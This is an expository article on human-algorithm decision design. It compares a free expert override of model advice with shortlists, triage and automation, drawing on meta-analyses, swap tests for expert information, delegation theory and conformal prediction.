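# Expert decisions with algorithmic advice: free override or a restricted set of options

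## The choice between overriding a model and choosing from its list

Hospitals, courts, retailers and employers use statistical and machine-learning models to score the options in a case before a person decides. Whoever sets up such a system can give that person discretion to choose any option, whatever the model advises, or they can restrict the choice with a rule or an interface that removes options or limits how far a decision may depart from the advice. Researchers usually call the person who decides the "expert", although many of their experiments recruit paid online participants rather than doctors or judges.

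Suppose sixteen diagnoses could explain a feverish patient's symptoms, and a model has used the patient's record to give each one a probability. With no advice, the clinician never sees those probabilities and picks from all sixteen diagnoses. With ordinary advice, the screen shows the model's top candidate, say malaria, and the clinician may accept it or override it by entering any of the other fifteen. A lenient shortlist shows malaria, dengue and typhoid next to an "Other" button that opens the remaining thirteen. A strict shortlist shows the same three without the button. Under automation, the system records malaria without the clinician's input.

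Suppose the patient has leptospirosis, which is not among the three options. The clinician can still diagnose it correctly in the first three designs but not in the last two. If the patient instead has typhoid and the clinician would have guessed leptospirosis without help, the strict shortlist blocks that mistake and gives the clinician another chance to choose typhoid. The argument about restriction depends mostly on how often each of these cases occurs.

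Two properties separate the designs: which options the clinician can choose freely, and what it costs to choose anything else.

| Design | Options open without extra cost | Cost of leaving that set |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | All sixteen | There is nothing to leave |
| Advice with override | All sixteen | None |
| Lenient shortlist | Three | A click, a delay or a written reason |
| Strict shortlist | Three | Leaving is impossible |
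| Automation | One, which the system enters | Leaving is impossible |

How hard it is to choose something outside the list is a matter of degree. An "Other" button that opens at once barely restricts the expert, but one that requires a supervisor's signature at three in the morning may work much like a strict list. When the decision is a number, such as how many coats a shop should order, the options open to the expert are a range around the model's figure, and a rule that limits changes to a fixed size is a bounded adjustment.

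The size of the set can also vary. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes it adjustable. The system rescales an AI agent's scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst 0, then offers every action whose score lies within a chosen distance of the best. A distance of 1 allows any action, while a distance of 0 allows only the agent's highest-scoring action, ignoring a small random term in the formula.

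*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives a reason other than distrust of experts for making them choose from the model's list. The restriction lets the designer control coverage, the share of cases in which the correct answer is on the list. If coverage is 95 per cent, the expert is certain to fail in the other 5 per cent, and the designer can weigh that known loss against the help a shorter list gives in the rest. If the expert may leave the list, the result also depends on how well the expert can tell when to leave it, which is much harder to know in advance. The paper also points out that restriction is already routine in some expert work, such as flying, where automated systems prevent pilots from taking certain actions.

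### Defaults, rankings and filters

Real interfaces do not always fit the table. Suppose the clinician's form opens with malaria already ticked, but all sixteen diagnoses remain available and changing the tick takes one click. People may well leave the tick where it is out of haste or habit, and a designer may count on that. The form is still advice with override, because the definitions sort systems by what they permit and the clinician can choose any diagnosis.

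A vendor may call a system a "ranking" whether it advises clinicians or restricts their choices. A ranked list is advice if it shows all sixteen diagnoses. If it shows the top five and the clinician has to scroll for the rest, it is a lenient shortlist that takes very little effort to leave. If the list stops at five, it is a strict shortlist.

The extreme case of a shortlist with one option shows how the designs connect. If the shortlist is strict, the decision is automated, because the person can only confirm the model's choice. A lenient shortlist works like ordinary advice, except that it makes disagreeing harder.

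The recruiter's filter is the hardest example. A model discards 380 of 400 applicants, and a recruiter interviews whichever of the remaining twenty seem promising and hires one. This is a strict shortlist, although it looks like complete discretion to the recruiter. In one respect it is stricter than the clinician's, because the recruiter has never heard of the 380 discarded applicants and can't notice who is missing, whereas the clinician knows that leptospirosis exists and can notice its absence from the screen.

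One could also describe the filter as triage, in which the model decides some cases and leaves the others to the expert. Whether this fits depends on what counts as a case. The model has shortened the list of options if the decision is whom to hire, but it has decided 380 cases by itself if each applicant is a separate decision to reject or consider, which is probably the description that matters to a rejected applicant.

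Triage and shortlists are easier to tell apart in medicine. Under triage, a model might diagnose 700 of 1,000 patients and pass 300 to the clinician, who can choose any of the sixteen possible diagnoses for each. Under a strict shortlist, the clinician sees all 1,000 patients but chooses from a few diagnoses each time. The difference affects how clinicians can use private information, which is anything relevant they know about a case that the model does not. They cannot use it in the 700 cases that triage leaves to the model, whereas with a shortlist they can use it in every case, but only to choose among the listed diagnoses. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes deferral, the form of triage in which a model hands over cases, as delegation, because either the human or the model alone produces the final judgment. The distinction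 blurs when lists vary in length, since a system that offers one diagnosis in easy cases and all sixteen in hard ones amounts to triage.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The question of whether experts should be free to depart from a formula predates machine learning. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared forecasts by clinicians with forecasts from simple statistical rules. He found 16 to 20 usable studies, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, according to the passages in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the statistical forecast was about as good as the clinician's or better. Nearly all the studies concerned success in training or schooling, relapse into crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and Meehl thought it too early to generalise broadly. He was less reserved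 in a 1996 preface, where he wrote that at most 5 per cent of the 136 studies by then had found the clinician's informal method more accurate.

One early study resembles a modern experiment on overrides. Fourteen counsellors, all graduate students in psychology, forecast the first-year grades of 543 college entrants after interviewing each for about an hour. A formula that used only an aptitude test and high-school rank had a smaller average error than the counsellors. Counsellors who saw the formula's forecast before giving their own also tended to do worse than the formula, though this result was of borderline significance. Seeing the forecast still helped the weaker counsellors, who caught up with the better ones. So the advice helped the people who received it, but their changes to it seem to have made it worse. Later studies have repeatedly found both effects.

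Meehl gave the best-known argument for letting experts override a model. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning. It would be silly to follow the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. "Broken leg" is now the standard name for a case in which the expert knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. For example, a clinician might hear a patient mention at the door having waded through floodwater, which points to leptospirosis but appears nowhere in the record.

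No one seriously disputes that such cases exist, but an expert who is free to override the algorithm for a real broken leg can also override it for an imagined one. Campagner and colleagues turn this concern into a formal condition they call human correction: when the final decision follows the human against the algorithm, the algorithm must be wrong more often than right. This can be checked by counting how often the algorithm was wrong in those decisions.

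### How often expert and model together beat both

Most studies judge a team by whether it achieves complementarity, the result that expert and model together do better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the usual definition. Measure the average loss, or error, of the human, the AI system and the team on the same set of cases, and write these as L(H), L(AI) and L(team). The team achieves complementarity if

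L(team) < min{L(H), L(AI)}.

If a clinician alone misdiagnoses 20 patients in 100 and a model alone misdiagnoses 15, the pair must misdiagnose fewer than 15 to do better than both. A pair that misdiagnoses 17 improves on the clinician, which researchers call augmentation, but the model alone would make fewer errors.

Ferrario and colleagues list some awkward features of the definition. A poor clinician and a poor model can meet it by being slightly less bad together. An overall gain can hide losses for one group of patients. The calculation requires the correct answers, so nobody can do it when the decision is being made, and it leaves out the time and attention needed to achieve the gain.

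The choice of benchmark also matters. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a stricter one, which takes the better of the two answers in each case and then averages across cases. If the clinician's 20 errors and the model's 15 coincide in just 4 patients, the number of errors to beat falls from 15 to 4. Ferrario proves that a team whose final answer is always either the human's or the AI's can match this benchmark through perfect selection but never beat it. The benchmark is therefore a good measure of how far a team falls short of perfect selection, but a strange test of whether to adopt a system. A shortlist can also produce an answer that neither side began with, since a clinician whose first choice is excluded may settle on the model's second choice.

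For some time, the main reference on how often teams pass the ordinary test was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some of the experiments studied doctors, others students or paid online workers. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. Teams beat humans alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but scored 0.23 below the better of the human and the AI.

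An average over such different experiments is a poor guide to any one of them, so it is more informative to split the results by whether the human or the AI did better alone. When the human did better, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with 73 per cent accuracy. People sorting pictures of birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73 per cent. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves on it.

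In more than 95 per cent of the systems in that meta-analysis, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The disappointing average therefore mostly reflects how people perform with advice, and does not necessarily apply to other ways of combining people and models, such as restricting the human to a set of options.

Newer work on generative AI has found a similar result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Teams did better where human and AI handled different parts of the task, but *AutoAnalysis* treats this as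 an idea for future experiments to test, because such studies differ in other ways too.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, interpret the older studies more hopefully. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis had conditions that told participants whether their answers were right. Without this feedback, people have little chance to discover where the model is weak. Teams with feedback did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (0.12), and teams without it did slightly worse (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper among studies that also showed explanations of the AI's output. No study had assigned feedback at random, so other differences may explain the pattern. If the pattern holds up, teaching experts to override well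 would be an alternative to restricting their options. Such training would be hard where outcomes arrive late or never, as often happens in medicine and hiring.

Evidence from practising clinicians is thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies that compared work with and without a language model's help. Only two contributed to the pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy, and its margin of error was too wide to support a conclusion. In studies that also tested the model alone, the assisted clinicians did not always outperform it. Most of the 140 studies in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits for human-AI teams, but they defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

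Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven sets of clinical readings in which medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then gave a final answer. Five of the seven used a simulated AI. In three sets, the clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone (complementarity). These were the only three in which the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. On spinal X-rays, accuracy rose from 0.79 for the orthopaedists and 0.78 for the AI to 0.88 together, though with only twelve images. On knee scans, the radiologists scored 0.76, the AI 0.80 and the two together 0.77. In 440 of the knee readings, the radiologists kept an answer that differed from the AI's, and they were right in 202 of them, slightly less than half.

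A free override thus disappoints most often when the model is strong. Straitouri and colleagues tested a strict restriction with a strong model, in a computer game about containing wildfires with 1,600 participants. The AI agent playing alone far outscored unaided players. Players who had to choose from the agent's list of actions beat unaided players by about 30 per cent and the agent by a little over 2 per cent.

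## When the right to override improves decisions

Letting an expert override a model changes only the decisions the expert overrides. It therefore raises accuracy only if the expert is right more often in those cases than the model would have been.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a model alone gives the right answer in 850. One expert overrides the model in 100 cases. The expert is right in 40 of these, the model would have been right in 55, and both are wrong in the other five. These overrides lower accuracy from 85 to 83.5 per cent. A more selective expert overrides the model in only 20 cases and is right in 15, while the model would have been right in four others. This raises accuracy from 85 to 86.1 per cent.

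In general, suppose the expert overrides a share q of all cases, and on those cases the expert is right with frequency e and the model with frequency m. Accuracy then changes by

q × (e − m).

This is 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.55) for the first expert, a loss of 1.5 points, and 0.02 × (0.75 − 0.20) for the second, a gain of 1.1 points.

If a case has only two possible answers, either the clinician or the model is right whenever the two disagree. The requirement then becomes the human correction condition of Campagner and colleagues, which is that more than half of the overrides must be right. They prove that if the model is more accurate than the clinician and the final decision always follows an answer both agree on, the team is more accurate than either member if and only if it meets this condition. With sixteen diagnoses, it is not enough for the model to be wrong in more than half of the overridden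 cases. It could be wrong in 60 of 100 while the clinician's replacement is right in only 30, and those overrides would result in ten fewer correct diagnoses.

Clinicians sometimes meet the condition and sometimes fall far short of it. In one of the data sets that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, medical professionals from across Europe rated possible bleeding in short endoscopy videos, with help from a simulated AI. They kept an answer that differed from the AI's in 1,059 readings and were right in 410, so taking the AI's answer each time would have produced 239 more correct readings. In another, 21 endoscopists judged clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. They kept an answer that differed from the tool's 1,205 times and were right 954 times. The AI was right in 83 per cent of the bleeding readings but only 73 per cent of the colorectal ones.

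An employer can't score overrides this way because it never sees how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. This is one reason some firms have run trials that block overrides.

### Why experts override the wrong cases

Improving on an accurate model is hard partly because the expert has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. If a model is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, an expert might correct 20 per cent of its errors and wrongly override 6 per cent of its right answers. That expert has real skill, being more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. But the overrides correct 30 cases and spoil 51, which lowers accuracy from 85 to 82.9 per cent.

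Overrides improve accuracy only if the rate at which the expert corrects the model's wrong answers, divided by the rate at which they overrule its right ones, exceeds the ratio of the model's right answers to its wrong ones. That threshold is about 5.7 for a model with 85 per cent accuracy and 19 for one with 95 per cent. An expert whose overrides improved on an old model's decisions can therefore make a better model's decisions worse without having lost any skill.

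The other part is how people use advice. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suggest that people hardly select cases at all. According to their hypothesis, which they call naïve advice weighting, a person's final forecast is

w × (own forecast) + (1 − w) × (model's forecast),

and the weight w stays the same whether or not the person knows something the model doesn't.

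Suppose a shop's buyer always averages her own sales forecast with a model's. In an ordinary week, the model forecasts sales of 100 coats and she forecasts 140, but her figure is only a noisier reading of sales data the model has already used. The shop sells 100, so her final forecast of 120 is 20 too high. In another week, she knows that the rival shop across the road has just closed. The model still forecasts 100, she forecasts 180, and the shop sells 180, so her final forecast of 140 is 40 too low. She should have given her own forecast almost no weight in the first week and almost all the weight in the second. Giving it more weight every week would reduce the second error but increase the first.

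Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the hypothesis online, asking participants to forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available to them. Participants did tend to give the algorithm a constant weight, following it too closely when they had valuable private information and not closely enough when they had none. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked, and error fell by 25 per cent. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm only because of private information, which cut error by 34 per cent. A professional coat buyer may know better than an online participant what the sales data already contain, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a real shop. Telling buyers which features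 the algorithm uses still seems likely to help, because they can't judge whether a fact is private without knowing which data the algorithm uses.

A designer can also change what experts are asked. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking them how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for information it did not use, rather than asking for a complete forecast. The buyer would answer "up by 80" in the week the rival closed and "no change" in an ordinary week. The paper proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. A complete forecast combines what only the buyer knows with her rough estimate from information the algorithm already uses more precisely, and the random error in that estimate makes it harder to recover what only she knows.

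Overconfidence makes people worse at choosing when to override. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people respond too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they trust their own information too much rather than the AI too little. In their analysis, the best policy automates the cases in which the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. This favours triage over a general right to override, at least for tasks in which the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors.

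People can also misjudge how much their own view adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a decision-maker who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two badly. Its main example is correlation neglect, or treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. If a clinician and a model both use the same blood test, their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If they disagree, the clinician may count the blood test in favour of her own view even though the model's recommendation already reflects it.

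Even a perfectly rational expert faces an obstacle, because she may not know how good the model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can find a way of using an AI's forecast that is guaranteed not to do worse than ignoring it, and does better in at least some of the situations she considers possible. If she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, any new signal in them would help. Without that knowledge, the answer depends on whether her errors and the AI's tend to coincide. She can secure an improvement if the AI has at least some minimum relation to the truth and its errors do not rise and fall with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee survives only when

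γ < δ × (share of the variance in her own forecasts that is noise),

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth.

The more an expert's errors overlap with the AI's, the better the AI has to be, or the worse the expert has to be, before she can safely rely on it. Byun and Wilder see this as a step towards automation, since she then uses the AI mostly to make up for her own weakness. They compared human forecasts with those of large language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found positively correlated errors. Prompting the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

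### Testing whether experts know something extra

If experts have no information the model lacks, and the model makes the best possible use of its data, overrides can't improve accuracy. A designer would therefore want to know whether the experts have such information. Comparing their accuracy with the model's doesn't settle this, because an expert may see something decisive that the model lacks and still forecast badly if she uses the rest of the information crudely.

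*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether an expert's forecasts contain information about the outcome that the model's inputs do not. If they contain none, then among cases with the same inputs, the forecasts are statistically independent of the outcome. The test looks for evidence against that independence by swapping forecasts between cases.

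The researchers first pair patients who are identical, or as close as possible, on every input the model uses. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the physicians' two decisions. They then count the errors in the altered record and repeat the procedure many times. If the physicians had only the model's inputs to go on, it would not matter which of two identical patients received which decision, and the real record would look like any of the shuffled ones. If the real record contains fewer errors than almost all of them, the physicians must have used other information to tell the patients apart. The test's p-value is the share of shuffled records with no more errors than the real one.

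Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient. The model was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that combines nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a physician can ask about. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

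By that standard, the physicians admitted far too many patients, hospitalising 86 per cent when about 42 per cent needed it. They were right in 55 per cent of cases, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60 per cent. The physicians did catch slightly more of the patients who needed care, 99 per cent against 98 per cent for the rule, and they may reasonably have thought an unnecessary night in hospital was a smaller mistake than sending home someone who was bleeding.

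The swaps nevertheless gave strong evidence that the physicians had private information. Swapping the decisions for two patients changes the number of errors only if the patients differ in both decision and outcome, which was true of 44 of the 1,000 pairs with identical inputs. In 42 of those 44, the physicians had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other one home. If the decisions had been unrelated to the outcomes, the split would have been close to even.

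The test is weaker if the admission decision affects the outcome, as it may. An admitted patient can have an urgent procedure at once, while a discharged patient has to come back for one, so admission could create some of the apparent need for procedures. A gastrointestinal specialist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decided on the procedure, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The test also doesn't measure how well physicians use what they know. These physicians passed it by a wide margin, yet a crude rule based on the score matched or beat their overall accuracy.

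An expert's private information can also improve a decision when the expert has no right to override. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use the expert's judgement only to separate cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish, and a formula sets how much weight it gets. They prove that this improves on any algorithm restricted to the original data whenever the expert's judgement carries additional signal, and they show how to identify in advance the kinds of case where it does.

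*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) uses a related version of the framework to separate two reasons why an expert might add something. She may know a fact that is missing from the data, or she may apply a better rule to the same data than the algorithm can represent. A more flexible algorithm might learn the better rule, which would weaken the case for discretion, but it could not recover a fact that nobody recorded.

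Outside medicine, *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the swap test to five professional advisers at Georgia State University, who supported 520 students using an algorithm that flagged academic risk. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a timetable or sending the student to a careers service. For five of the interventions, the advisers' choice of students was related to later grades or persistence in a way that the recorded data could not explain. Those five made up about two thirds of all the interventions the advisers used. In their notes, the advisers mentioned money troubles, family circumstances and career plans, the kind of information an early-warning system lacks.

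This result is harder to interpret than the hospital one because an adviser tries to help the student instead of forecasting an outcome. A link between an intervention and good grades might mean that the adviser chose the right student, or only that she could tell who was already doing well. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish that an adviser targets help expertly, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. A randomised trial found that the advising programme as a whole raised graduation at Georgia State by 7 per cent. But the trial compared two packages of advice, and its other ten institutions saw no significant benefit.

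### When the expert wants something else

So far, the expert has wanted the right answer and sometimes missed it, but experts may also have aims of their own. A buyer who hates empty shelves will order more coats than the shop should stock, and a surgeon may recommend surgery a little too readily. Economists study this as the delegation problem. An agent, such as the buyer, knows the right decision but prefers a somewhat different one. The principal, such as the shop's owner, doesn't know the right decision, cannot pay the agent for deciding well, and can only choose which decisions to allow.

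According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977 and proved that in a simple standard case the best set of permitted options is an interval. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that this also holds when the agent's bias varies from case to case, provided it does not vary too sharply. If it does, the best set can contain only two options. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) worked out the best set for a much wider range of biases and found that intervals are optimal when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

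In the standard case, the right action θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expert sees θ exactly but prefers an action that is higher by a fixed amount b. The principal's loss from action y is (y − θ)². Under full discretion, the expert always picks θ + b, so the loss is always b². With no discretion, the principal does best to fix the action at 1/2, and the average loss is the variance of θ, 1/12.

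Now suppose the principal allows anything up to a cap c. When θ is below c − b, the expert still picks θ + b and the loss is b². When θ is higher, the expert picks c. The average loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

The first term covers the cases below the cap, and the second is the integral of (c − θ)² over the rest. Setting the derivative b² − (1 − c)² to zero gives c = 1 − b, and putting this back into the formula gives a loss of

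b² − 4b³/3.

This holds for b up to 1/2. At that point the cap has come down to 1/2, the expert always wants to exceed it, and no discretion remains. With two sizes of bias the losses are:

| Rule | Loss if b = 0.2 | Loss if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| No discretion | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Cap at 1 − b | 0.029 | 0.075 |

If the only choices were full discretion and a fixed action, the principal should prefer full discretion when b is below about 0.29. The cap beats both for any b between 0 and 1/2, although at b = 0.4 its loss is only about a tenth smaller than that of a fixed action.

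In the shop example, the right order is between 0 and 1,000 coats, and the buyer wants to order 200 too many. The owner's best rule is to forbid orders above 800 and allow all others. When the shop needs fewer than 600 coats, the buyer still orders 200 too many. The owner can't prevent this without knowing whether an order for 500, say, is inflated. When the shop needs more than 600, the buyer orders 800, which is too few if the shop needs 950. A cap of 800 balances the over-orders and under-orders because it is the average need in the cases where the cap binds. No lower limit is needed because this buyer never wants to order too few.

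By the same algebra, a better model weakens the case for discretion because it leaves less for the expert's private information to add, while her bias stays the same. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is the uncertainty left after the model's advice, and an improved model halves its width. Fixing the action at the middle of the range now gives a loss of 0.021, a quarter of what it was before. Giving an expert with b = 0.2 full discretion still gives a loss of 0.040, so it is now worse than fixing the action, although it was better with the old model. A cap still helps a little, with a loss of 0.019, but once the remaining range is no wider than 0.4, the owner should use the middle of it.

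A cap only makes sense if the options run from low to high, as doses, prison terms and order quantities do. A list of sixteen diagnoses has no such order, so delegation theory offers less guidance on shortlists.

### Hiring managers who see the test and the person

Recruiting is harder to fit into this framework, because a manager makes many yes-or-no decisions and the firm can see part of the evidence. Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, models a firm that hires a fixed share of a large applicant pool. Both the firm and the manager see each applicant's test result. Only the manager sees soft information, such as how the interview went, and only she knows whether she likes or dislikes the applicant. The firm wants the highest average quality among those hired, while the manager cares about both quality and her personal preferences.

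*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) compared full discretion with none. Frankel later looked for the best rule in between and found two equivalent ways to state it. The firm can fix the share of applicants to accept at each test result and let the manager choose whom. Or it can let her hire anyone she likes, as long as the average test score of her hires reaches a set minimum.

Suppose the second version sets a floor of 70 on the average score, and the manager has four places to fill. She can take someone who scored 46 if the other three average at least 78. No score disqualifies anyone, but each low scorer she takes leaves less room for another, so she will save that room for the applicants she feels most strongly about. A strict cut-off at 70 would have removed the applicant with 46 before the interview, however well they might have done in it.

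How much room she should get depends on how much of her enthusiasm reflects quality. Frankel works this out for the case in which quality, signals and biases all follow normal distributions. Among applicants with the same test score, let η be the variance in the manager's estimates of quality that comes from her private information, and let σ² be the variance of her personal biases. If she rates one applicant a point above another with the same score, the firm should expect the first to be better by

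η / (η + σ²)

points. If η is 4 and σ² is 1, her extra point is worth 0.8. If her biases are as variable as her information, it is worth half a point.

Given that discount, the best contract gives a manager more discretion when she is better informed, and less when she is more biased or the test is more informative. A better model has the same effect in the shop. As the manager's bias grows, she wants to hire more low scorers, but the firm has more reason to stop her.

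The firm may not know how well informed or biased its manager is. Frankel finds conditions under which a single floor is still the best rule. Managers with little private information and little bias stay above the floor because they mostly agree with the test. Those who go down to it are either well informed or strongly biased. The same floor applies to both, so it will sometimes restrict good judgement as well as favouritism.

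All this assumes a very large pool, but Frankel also calculated results for a firm that has between 12 and 96 applicants and hires a third of them. An average-score floor still achieved most of the best possible result. It also did better than sorting applicants into bands by score and fixing an acceptance rate for each band, because a manager with few applicants in each band has little room to act on an exceptional interview.

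### Honest mistakes, learning and effort

Holmström's expert knows the right action exactly, and Frankel's manager knows precisely how much her interviews are worth, so neither makes honest mistakes. Suppose instead that the buyer wants exactly what the owner wants but misjudges the right order, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and that her errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. If she acts on her judgement without allowing for its unreliability, her average loss is 0.3², or 0.090, which is worse than fixing the order at the middle. A cap is designed for a buyer who always orders too much and deals with only half of this buyer's errors, so a limit on changes in both directions (a bounded adjustment) suits her better.

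The theory also covers some honest mistakes. Frankel notes that a manager may give social skills too much weight because she sincerely believes that her interviews reveal more about quality than the firm thinks they do. In the model, she is equivalent to a manager who favours charming people. The overconfidence that Agarwal and Moehring describe can therefore justify the same restriction as favouritism, although a firm might prefer to start by showing the overconfident manager how her past hires turned out.

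That remedy involves learning, which these models also leave out. Each treats the expert's knowledge and bias as fixed, but an expert may learn from feedback to override better, and she can't get that practice under a strict rule. The organisation can learn from overrides too. If advisers' notes at Georgia State keep mentioning unpaid fees, the university could add unpaid fees to the early-warning system. That information, once a reason to give advisers discretion, would no longer be known only to them. But Frankel's contract does not depend on how the people hired perform, so a manager with ten years of poor choices would face the same floor as before.

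Economists have studied effort more than anything else Frankel's model omits. The manager in that model gets her soft information without working for it, but real interviews take time, and an expert who expects a rule to decide has little reason to prepare. Ball and Gao analyse an expert who must first put in effort, which may or may not reveal the right action. Allowing more options gives her a reason to make that effort, but so does removing the option she would choose if she knew nothing.

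Ball and Gao find that when the expert's bias is small, the best permitted set has an upper limit and excludes a range of options around the one she would choose without research. Suppose a buyer wants 100 coats too many and would order 600 without research. If the owner forbids orders between 500 and 710, the uninformed buyer will settle for 500, which is also the owner's best guess, while a buyer who has done the research can still order 300 or 800 if her findings support it. The rule does harm when research shows that 600 is the right order. This harm is smaller if the buyer has a slight bias, because the owner can then make staying uninformed unpleasant for her while keeping her uninformed order at the owner's best guess. Ball and Gao prove that, for some levels of effort that research requires, the owner is better off with a slightly biased buyer than with an unbiased one.

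## How a shortlist with a known error rate is built

Delegation theory offers little guidance on shortlists, so a designer who wants to restrict the clinician to a few diagnoses needs another way to decide how many to list and how often the list may omit the correct one. The usual tool is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's probabilities to build lists containing the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent.

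The method needs some past cases with known answers that played no part in training the model. The designer gives each one a score, most simply one minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If a patient had dengue and the model gave dengue 0.70, the score is 0.30. The designer then sorts the scores from low to high and picks one as the cut-off. With n past cases and an error target α, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, take the score in position

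(1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up.

For a new patient, the list contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 19 past cases and an error target of 10 per cent, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.82, the list contains every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 0.18. If the feverish patient's probabilities are 0.41 for malaria, 0.27 for dengue, 0.19 for typhoid and 0.06 for leptospirosis, the clinician sees the first three. If the next patient has a probability of 0.88 for malaria, the clinician sees only malaria.

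The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. If the patient comes from the same population as the 19 earlier ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model tends to produce longer lists. But it requires new patients to resemble the earlier ones, so an outbreak that changed the mix of diseases could invalidate it.

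The 90 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 19 past cases the designer might have drawn. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the distribution of coverage for a system built from one such set. With 19 cases, the standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and the finished system has roughly a one in twelve chance of covering fewer than 80 per cent of patients. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about one point.

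With this simple score, the list can be empty for the patients about whom the model is least certain, because all the diagnoses may fall below 0.18 when the model spreads its probability over many of them. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let the expert choose from all the options when that happens.

### Rare diseases and hard cases

Shortlists can meet a target of including the right answer for 90 per cent of patients overall and still miss it far more often than one time in ten for one group. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* illustrates this with invented figures for a skin clinic where 95 per cent of the patients are white and 5 per cent are black. If the lists include the right answer for 92 per cent of the white patients and 62 per cent of the black patients, the overall rate is still just over 90 per cent.

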